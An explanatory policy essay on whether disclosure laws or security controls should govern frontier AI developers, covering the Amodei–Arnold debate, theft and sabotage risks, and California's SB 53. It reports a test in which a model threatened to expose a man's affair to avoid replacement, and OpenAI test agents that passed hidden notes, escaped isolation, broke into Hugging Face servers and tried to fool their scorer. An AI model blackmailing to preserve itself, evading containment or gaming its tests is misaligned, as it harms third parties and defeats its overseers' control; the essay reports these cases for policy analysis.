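# Disclosure Requirements and Security Controls for Frontier AI Developers

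## The question and the two positions

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A government worried about what these models can do, or who might get hold of them, can impose disclosure requirements, which make a developer tell the public or an authority about its safety tests and its plans for handling danger. It can also impose security controls, which make the developer guard its models, methods and staff against theft, sabotage and misuse. California, New York and Illinois have all passed disclosure laws since 2025. People who agree that frontier AI is dangerous disagree about whether disclosure is enough when the adversary is a foreign intelligence service.

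The dispute took its present shape in the summer of 2025. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a national transparency standard. In August, Jason Ross Arnold replied in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that transparency could not keep spies out of a laboratory. By the end of 2026, Amodei had moved much of the way towards that view.

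### Models, tests and plans

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, which takes a great deal of time and money, but copying the file takes little of either. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt a stolen American model to its own ends. A rival can also steal algorithmic insights, the know-how for building a model. These are in code, internal documents and people's heads, so securing the server that holds the weights does not protect the insights.

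A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in dangerous ways. Testers might check how much a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network. Amodei described a test for dangerous behavior in 2025, according to *Anthropic CEO*, The Hill's news report on his proposal. A model with access to a man's emails learned that a newer model would soon replace it, and threatened to tell his wife about his affair unless he dropped the plan.

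The developer's plan for acting on such results is its safety framework, which states which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CSET describes a preliminary consensus that under such a framework the developer should identify risks, set thresholds of intolerable risk, test its models, research ways to reduce the risks, and decide who in the company is responsible for this work. A separate document, the system card, is released with a model and reports its tests and their results. Companies were writing both kinds of document before any law required them to.

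### Three duties a law can impose

If a competent team of hackers could break into a developer's servers within a week, whether the developer is breaking the law depends on the kind of duty it is under. Under a duty to disclose, it complies as long as it describes its poor defences truthfully. Under a duty to meet a security standard, it is in breach until its defences meet the standard, however honestly it describes them. Under a duty to obtain permission, it may not release the model (or, in stricter versions, train it or use it internally) until an authority is satisfied. Sam Liccardo, a member of Congress, describes requiring permission as the ordinary work of a regulator, who sets safety rules in advance and keeps a product off the market until it meets them.

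Real proposals mix these duties, and a rule about security can still be a disclosure requirement. In a comment on a working group's report about AI policy, Anthropic welcomed the idea that laboratories should disclose how they secure their models from theft. Such a rule would show outsiders where a company's security is weak but leave the company to fix it.

### What Amodei and Anthropic proposed in 2025

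Amodei published his proposal as an opinion piece in the *New York Times* on 5 June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. He called the ban too blunt (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, 2025). He understood the wish to avoid fifty different rulebooks, but argued that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state nor national rules.

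Amodei asked the White House and Congress for a federal transparency standard instead. According to The Hill, developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, explain how they planned to reduce the risks, and disclose what they had done after the tests to make the models safe. States could pass similarly narrow laws until a national standard replaced them. Amodei thought the change would be easy because it would legally require what many large developers already did. It would also inform Congress, "so that lawmakers can decide whether further government action is needed".

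A month later, Anthropic published a fuller version, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It would cover only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each covered company would publish a Secure Development Framework, Anthropic's term for a safety framework, on a public website with sensitive passages redacted, and certify that it was following the framework. It would also publish a system card whenever it deployed a model and update the card after any substantial revision.

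Lying about compliance would become illegal, so employees who reported it would gain whistleblower protection. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and current and former employees of AI companies had complained, in an open letter that CSET quotes, that many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. Anthropic also wanted a statute because companies can stop voluntary disclosures at any time, and might be most tempted to do so as their models grow more powerful.

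Anthropic said the Secure Development Framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. It did not list theft of model weights, so despite its name, the framework would not have required developers to guard against spies. Anthropic also opposed fixed government standards for now, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. It called security practices immature too, but gave less explanation. The argument is weaker for security, since background checks and limits on server access go out of date more slowly than tests of a model's abilities.

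### Arnold's reply

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. He does not oppose disclosure, and he called Amodei's plan a reasonable middle ground for a politically constrained moment. But he says disclosure and product safety are the main aims of regulation for a pharmaceutical firm, and a laboratory working towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) seems to him closer to a private nuclear facility or a bioweapons laboratory. Rival intelligence services already target such a laboratory, and the first state to develop such AI might gain a lasting military and economic advantage.

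Much of Arnold's evidence comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy whose staff had unusual access to the industry. The report covered attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, Chinese-made components that might serve as back doors, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware draws. He also cites a former FBI director's remark that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, and the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google. He complains that such prosecutions catch spies only after a breach. He wants duties that increase with the danger of the model, up to near-military security for the most dangerous, rather than uniformly light regulation.

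Arnold's evidence varies in strength, and although it makes the threat credible, it does not show how often attackers succeed. The FBI figure covers Chinese espionage in general and does not count cases at AI laboratories separately. Arnold writes that Chinese intelligence "probably" has access to the model weights already, but he cites no confirmed theft of a frontier model.

### The argument, premise by premise

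Arnold was writing a short article for readers of a defence magazine. Set out in full, his case needs five premises:

1. The risks include deliberate attack by foreign states.
2. Disclosure lowers a risk only if someone acts on the information.
3. No such response stops a state attacker in time.
4. Companies left alone protect their models less than the nation needs.
5. Controls imposed by government would work, at an acceptable cost.

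Premises 1 to 3 imply that disclosure alone cannot manage the risk of state attack, but they don't establish what to do instead. A reader could accept all three and still oppose government controls, either because companies will protect their own property well enough or because the controls would do more harm than they prevent. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to answer these two objections.

Premise 1 is empirical, and few people in the debate deny it. Even CSET, which favours light measures, says that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can state the rate of attempts with confidence, because skilled spies leave no trace and a company that finds a spy may not disclose it.

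Premise 2 is nearly a matter of logic, since publishing a report does not by itself change a company's security controls. The "someone" who must act could be a legislator, a customer who buys elsewhere, or the company itself, fixing problems before it has to publish. Whether any of them does act is an empirical question, and Amodei is more hopeful about it than Arnold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, rivals take much more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience as an employer, and he concedes that commercial pressure also works against responsible practices.

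The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also empirical. Stealing a file takes only as long as transferring it, and no later statute or lawsuit can recover the copy, whereas public responses to a disclosure take months or years. The premise therefore seems sound for an attack already under way, but it is weaker over a longer period. If a company disclosed weak defences this year, Congress passed a security law next year, and a state attacker made a serious attempt the year after, the disclosure would have helped to stop the attacker through the law. How likely this is depends on how quickly legislators act compared with attackers.

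Premise 4 is part fact and part judgement. Investigators can measure how well a company protects its model weights, but how much protection the nation "needs" depends on how much risk the public should bear. Advocates of light-touch regulation reply that a developer already has every reason to prevent theft. That is true of its own losses, but a theft would also harm people with no stake in the company, and the developer has no commercial reason to spend money protecting them.

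Another reason to accept premise 4 is that even a willing company may be outmatched. Arnold calls it a recipe for failure to ask commercial firms to defend themselves against a determined state. CSET thinks that even developing the option of securing some weights against such attackers could take years, because it is hard to protect a model that large numbers of untrusted people are using. An outmatched company needs help rather than the order an unwilling one needs, so CSET suggests that agencies share threat intelligence and their experience of running secure facilities. Arnold wants the government to combine orders with help and to pay part of the bill.

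Arnold says least about premise 5, which depends on both an empirical question, whether controls work, and a value judgement about whether their drawbacks are acceptable. He points out that the country already takes such precautions with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons, but he doesn't estimate how much the controls would cost or how far they would slow research or reduce openness. He also writes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build while models advance in months. If so, controls ordered today would come too late for the next few generations of models, which weakens his case. He reasonably concludes that work should start at once, but models would remain exposed for years whatever Congress does.

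### Whether Amodei thought transparency was enough

Arnold says Amodei assumes that "transparency alone" can manage the threats from very powerful AI. Amodei's statements at the time do not support this. In the same opinion piece, he praised export controls on AI chips to China, as The Hill reported, and presented disclosure as a way for Congress to learn whether it should do more. Anthropic called its July proposal a first step. Amodei had already asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative that is unlikely to be biased in his favor.

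A narrower version of the charge holds. The 2025 proposals did not require companies to protect their model weights, and the plan was to gather evidence before regulating. But the first evidence of espionage may come only after the weights have been stolen.

By June 2026 Amodei no longer favoured waiting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the risks would take, so early rules might have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. He writes that transparency and export controls were "not enough" but had seemed like all that was possible. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological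 weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, and developers to be required to meet strong security standards for their weights and stage regular attacks on their own defences.

Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", a view Arnold might have expressed a year earlier. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have to secure the whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, publish an outline of their security programme, and give a designated agency the details on request. Disclosure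 duties would also grow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* mentions a risk report at least every six months and a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. By then, Anthropic was asking for mandatory disclosure, a mandatory security standard, and a government veto over deployment.

He went further in the autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on safety can keep up. His November sequel proposed five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) spells out:

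- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

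Amodei also asked for protection of model weights and confidential algorithmic information, as InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights.

The two men still differ somewhat, as their comparisons show. Amodei likens frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which an agency inspects before the public uses them, and says that a comparison with nuclear materials may become apt "perhaps relatively soon". In 2025, Arnold rejected the comparison with drugs and thought the one with nuclear materials already fitted.

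Neither man's programme is federal law. In June, the same month as Amodei's essay, an executive order from President Trump gave the government voluntary access to models but did not require approval, the Miami Herald reported. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled in late November, though the Democrats who take over Congress in January may revive it. Amodei's critics come from opposite directions. Representative Greg Casar wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for people to control, while The American Conservative sees rules that only rich incumbents can afford as the start of a cartel. The suspicion of self-interest is a good reason to examine premise 5, since an incumbent may accept costs that would put a newcomer out of business, but it has no bearing on whether foreign spies are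 at work.

### Disclosure as a precondition

One case for disclosure holds even if all of Arnold's argument is correct. CSET points out that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier strategic technologies and so knew what they could do, whereas private companies hold the knowledge about frontier AI. Until officials and outside experts can see that knowledge, they cannot respond sensibly to new capabilities, so any later policy depends on transparency. CSET wants companies to publish the specification that defines how a model should behave, enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether a company keeps to its own safety framework, and an account of who has access to the most powerful capabilities. More sensitive facts, such as a sudden gain in hacking ability, could go to a government body that passes them to the agencies that need them.

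Arnold's scheme depends on this kind of information. He would sort models by their capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning, by whether they keep their goals under pressure, and by their military uses. Someone has to test for those properties and show the government the results. But Congress could require every developer above a certain size to vet its staff and secure its model weights without seeing any safety evaluations. Disclosure is therefore a prerequisite for rules that scale with danger, but not strictly for basic security. It is also only as useful as the tests behind it. Liccardo calls laws on publishing safety protocols and test results good first steps that should not reassure anyone much, because tests of models are not very reliable.

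By September 2026 a broad coalition wanted more than disclosure as a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders and members on 16 September. They said that voluntary agreements had brought some visibility, but that this visibility would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and federal law that serves as a floor on which states can build.

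The signatories reached Arnold's conclusion about disclosure from different evidence. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. This evidence concerns accidents and corporate conduct, and if the signatories are right, it supports premise 2 and, where safety is concerned, premise 4. But the letter doesn't mention foreign espionage or the theft of weights, and the Senate could grant every request in it while leaving the weights as poorly guarded as before.

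## Five national-security risks and which policy reaches each

Arnold's argument starts from the premise that foreign states may deliberately attack AI developers. That is only one of the national-security risks of frontier AI, and a control that stops a spy may do nothing about a model that its own developer has misunderstood. Five risks need separating:

- Theft: someone copies a developer's model weights or algorithmic insights and uses them elsewhere.
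- Sabotage: an attacker damages a data centre, or damages or secretly alters a model, while the developer still holds it.
- Misuse by customers: someone uses the developer's own service to do harm.
- Loss of control: a model does harm that no person directed.
- A rival state's decisive lead: another country gets so far ahead in AI that others can neither defend themselves nor catch up in time.

One of these risks can lead to another. Theft makes misuse easier, because a thief can run a stolen model without the safeguards that its developer applies to paying customers (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Theft may also help a rival state catch up or pull ahead. But the risks begin differently, so disclosure and security controls can interrupt them at different steps. The table counts disclosure as acting at a step if someone who learns the information could use it to prevent or reduce the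 harm. Disclosure could also reduce all five risks more slowly, by persuading legislators to pass stricter laws, but the table doesn't include this effect.

| Risk | Steps from cause to harm | Where disclosure could act | Where a security control could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or algorithmic insights | (1) An insider or hacker gains access. (2) The thief copies the files. (3) The thief runs the model or builds a similar one. (4) The thief uses it to do harm. | Step 4: defenders who know the model's abilities can prepare for them. | Steps 1 and 2: staff vetting, limits on access, alerts when someone moves large files. |
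| Sabotage of models or data centres | (1) An attacker reaches a building, a supplier, or the training data or code. (2) The attacker breaks equipment or plants a hidden flaw. (3) Training stops, or the model fails when someone relies on it. | Step 3: the developer can warn users, if it has found the flaw. | Steps 1 and 2: guarded sites, checked suppliers, limits on who can change data and code. |
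| Misuse by customers | (1) The developer releases a capable model. (2) A hostile user gets an account. (3) The model helps with an attack. (4) The attack reaches its victims. | Step 1: test results can justify a narrower release. Step 4: warnings can reach victims and other developers. | Steps 2 and 3: identity checks, monitoring, blocking of dangerous requests. |
| Loss of control | (1) Training produces behaviour that the developer does not intend. (2) The developer judges the model safe enough to run. (3) The model acts outside its task. (4) People or outside systems suffer. | Step 2: outsiders can check the judgement. Step 4: victims can learn what hit them. | Step 3: isolation and monitoring, if they are strong enough for the model. |
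| A rival state's decisive lead | (1) The rival gathers chips, researchers and know-how. (2) It trains a model far better than anyone else's. (3) It turns the model into military or economic power. (4) Other states cannot respond in time. | Step 3: officials who know what such models can do can strengthen defences. | Step 1: only for the part of the know-how that the rival would steal. |

### Theft: the case of Linwei Ding

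The best-documented recent theft from a frontier developer involved know-how rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use these files to build the kind of supercomputer that trains Google's models, but not to run the models themselves.

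While still employed by Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google identification card while he was promoting his company in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

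Safety reports, however good or frequent, would not have made Google's files harder to copy. An alert when an employee uploads confidential documents to a personal account might have stopped the engineer early. Google detected and reported the copying, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes, but by then the secrets had left the company.

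The courts have established less about China's role. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The prosecution had shown ties to Chinese companies, which are distinct from the Chinese state. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury he never did what he allegedly intended to do with the documents.

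Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the ruling on espionage, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Beijing replied that China's achievements in AI have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. For now, the case is strong evidence that a trusted employee can remove valuable know-how for most of a year, but only weak evidence that a foreign government was behind it.

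A second case shows how easily outsiders can reach a restricted model. In April 2026 members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that a few companies could test it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The group could send requests to the model, but no report says that they copied its weights. Copying would be harder to contain, because a developer can cut off intruders using its own servers but cannot switch off a copy running elsewhere.

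### Sabotage

Sabotage has the least public evidence of the five risks. Most of it concerns weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a data centre's vulnerability to the cheap attack that Arnold cites from Gladstone AI's report. The nearest recent case, in July 2026, involved no human saboteur. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) disrupted OpenAI's research systems during a test that went wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed, and later substituted a file they controlled for one that other test systems relied on. OpenAI found no evidence that any of those systems had used the replacement.

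A person with the same access might instead have targeted a model in training. Some sabotage is obvious, such as a power failure that stops a training run, and the developer loses time and money. An attacker who alters training data or code could do worse by making the model fail, or obey the attacker, when it receives a particular signal. A safety evaluation might reveal the flaw, but the attacker would choose a signal that testers were unlikely to try. The developer could then publish honest test results for a model that an enemy had altered. Limits on who can change the data and code are therefore a better defence than reports on the finished model. Once someone has found a flaw, though, a prompt warning would matter a great deal to an army or a power company using the model.

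### Misuse by customers

A foreign state can use a frontier model for attacks by opening an account, without stealing the model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty targets worldwide. The newsletter *AI Roundup 144* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made only four to six critical decisions. If Anthropic's attribution to China is right, this is the clearest recent case of a state using a frontier model as a weapon. Perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented it, because the attackers used the service Anthropic sells.

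The relevant security controls apply to customers. A developer can check who they are, look for patterns of use that resemble an attack, and block dangerous requests. Disclosure can help by showing which models need such controls. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, citing cybersecurity. In June the Trump administration restricted access to both Mythos and Fable 5, a general-access model that Anthropic had modified to be worse at hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Officials would have had little reason to act if they had not known what the models could do.

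Such restrictions also keep the models from people who would use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to the Hindustan Times article, the government and the companies are struggling to agree on how to release powerful models while taking these defenders into account. Preventing theft is simpler because nobody outside the company has a legitimate use for stolen weights.

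### Loss of control: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incident that disrupted OpenAI's research systems did more damage to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets that people share. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

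In May, agents in training had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software service, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After the software service failed on 4 July, the security team repaired it and removed the agents' access, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what the agents' notes and internet access implied for its ability to contain them.

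The agents were back online within a day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of what the agents were doing. The three researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the dangers of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. In their reasoning,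 agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway.

Here, outside access produced a better explanation than the developer's own. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A developer that believed the first explanation might only hide the answers better, and the agents would still have a reason to attack the scorer. The investigators could read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they did not examine the earlier training incidents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published. They state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

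Disclosure also helped identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the two companies found they were looking at some of the same stolen credentials. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If the target had been a foreign government, its officials might have spent those days believing the United States had attacked them.

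But the announcement came three days after the break-in ended. OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in began. The security control partly worked, but the people who received the alert did not see how serious it was.

This doesn't show how often a released product would behave the same way. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The incident does show that a model can seriously harm another company before its release, without a foreign attacker. Members of Congress responded with bills that go well beyond disclosure. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an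 imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems.

### A rival state's decisive lead

A rival state could gain a decisive lead without attacking a laboratory. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones partly through their own work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, still trailed the best American models but was good enough to alarm Washington, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the model's ability came from training on the outputs of American models and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

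A lack of chips seems to have held back Chinese developers more than a lack of secrets. In leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang has reasons to blame chips for his company's position, but if he is right, export controls on chips affect China's main obstacle, while safety reports and guarded servers in California do not.

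Theft could still narrow the American lead. A stolen model spares the thief the cost of training, though running it for many users also takes a lot of chips. Know-how like that in Ding's files could help a country get more out of the chips it has. Security controls protect the part of the lead that comes from models and know-how, but they may slow the research that maintains it, since tighter access rules hinder researchers too.

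Disclosure helps by giving a country time to prepare. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. US authorities said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. But according to ProtoThema, foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages to read later. The longer banks and ministries keep using the old encryption methods, the more messages these services could collect.

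If a developer tells the government early, the government can change its encryption before a rival builds or steals a similar model. For a discovery of this kind, a confidential report to an agency provides most of the benefit of disclosure. Publishing the method itself would be foolish, and a public report might give the rival the information it lacks.

All this is evidence of a close contest, and no state has publicly demonstrated a lead that others could not counter. A decisive lead is still a forecast about what future AI might make possible, whereas theft, misuse and loss of control have already happened in some form.

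### How much of the evidence points to states

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though the Financial Times reported in December 2026, based on assessments of their security, that OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to the most skilled state hackers. The lack of confirmed cases is hard to interpret, because skilled spies may leave no trace and a government that learns of a theft from its own agents may keep it secret to protect them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants them to receive classified threat assessments, which suggests that the government holds relevant evidence the companies have not seen.

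This uncertainty should not count in favour of either side. If every missing report is treated as a sign of skilled spying, no evidence could disprove the claim that spying is taking place. But a response that waits for a confirmed theft will come too late.

The premise that states are among the attackers is still sound, though the public evidence for it comes mainly from misuse of models rather than theft of weights. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, a group backed by China has already used an American model for espionage, and such a group would probably want a copy that Anthropic could not monitor. But the premise does not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which no state took part.

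### Two hard cases

A developer can meet every duty to disclose and still have its model stolen. For example, a company might find through flawless testing that its new model can break into well-defended networks, publish an accurate report, sell access only to vetted customers and block dangerous requests. An engineer could then copy the weights for a foreign intelligence service. The report would still be accurate, but the vetting and blocking take place on the company's servers, so they would not apply to the stolen copy. The thief could also retrain the model to remove any refusals to help with attacks.

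Disclosure alone does not prevent the theft of model weights. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, or using an alert that halts large transfers, could prevent it. The developer's report is still of some use after a theft, because defenders who know what the model can do can repair the weaknesses it is best at finding, but they will see the urgency only if they know or assume that the theft took place. Foreign spies can also use the report to identify which company's model is most worth stealing, although they could probably work that out from the news.

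Suppose a developer's defences keep out every spy, but its safety evaluations are too short to reveal that its model tends to break rules when a task lasts for days. The developer concludes that the model is safe and lets it work on the company's internal systems. Defences against intruders don't protect against this mistake, because the model is already inside and has permission to be there.

Outside experts could catch the error if the developer discloses enough. A developer that reports only its conclusion would pass on the mistake in good faith. If it also reports how long the tests lasted and what the model did in them, experts could question that conclusion. Access to the test records would help more, though experts could still miss the problem.

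Security controls still matter in the second case, because a developer can isolate and monitor its own models as well as keep intruders out. OpenAI was doing both. But the developer has to decide how strong the isolation should be and how to respond to alarms, and if it misjudges its model, it is likely to get those decisions wrong too. Controls that leave less to the developer's judgement would be more robust. For example, if OpenAI had required any test to stop as soon as an agent got round its isolation, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to decide whether the alert was serious.

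## What disclosure laws require of AI developers

California's disclosure law had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state's emergency office did not think OpenAI had to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. What a disclosure law reveals depends on who receives the information, what triggers the duty to disclose, and what the developer must describe.

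The audience for a disclosure can be the public, a regulator, or officials cleared to read classified material. Publication lets customers, journalists and outside experts judge a company, but foreign spies can read it too. A regulator can keep a report confidential and ask questions about it. Some information, such as a new method a model has found for breaking encryption, is suitable only for a classified channel.

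A calendar date, the release of a model or an incident can trigger the duty to disclose. A quarterly report is due even if nothing has happened, a release report only if the company releases a model, and an incident report only if the company notices an incident that fits the legal definition. Developers may have to disclose plans (as in a safety framework), test results (as in a system card) or events, which they usually report to a regulator in confidence.

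California and New York require both public and confidential disclosure, but neither state has created a classified channel. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch", and would have clarified their liability for harm. He then convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Their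 work became the basis for SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions from investors but few paying customers would therefore be exempt from most of the law. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that does not explain why a rich company at the frontier should be exempt. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

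A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

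- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions matter for national security because a cyberattack by a foreign army's hackers, using a stolen model under close human direction, would seem to fall outside the definition no matter how many people it killed.

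Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

Developers send other information confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

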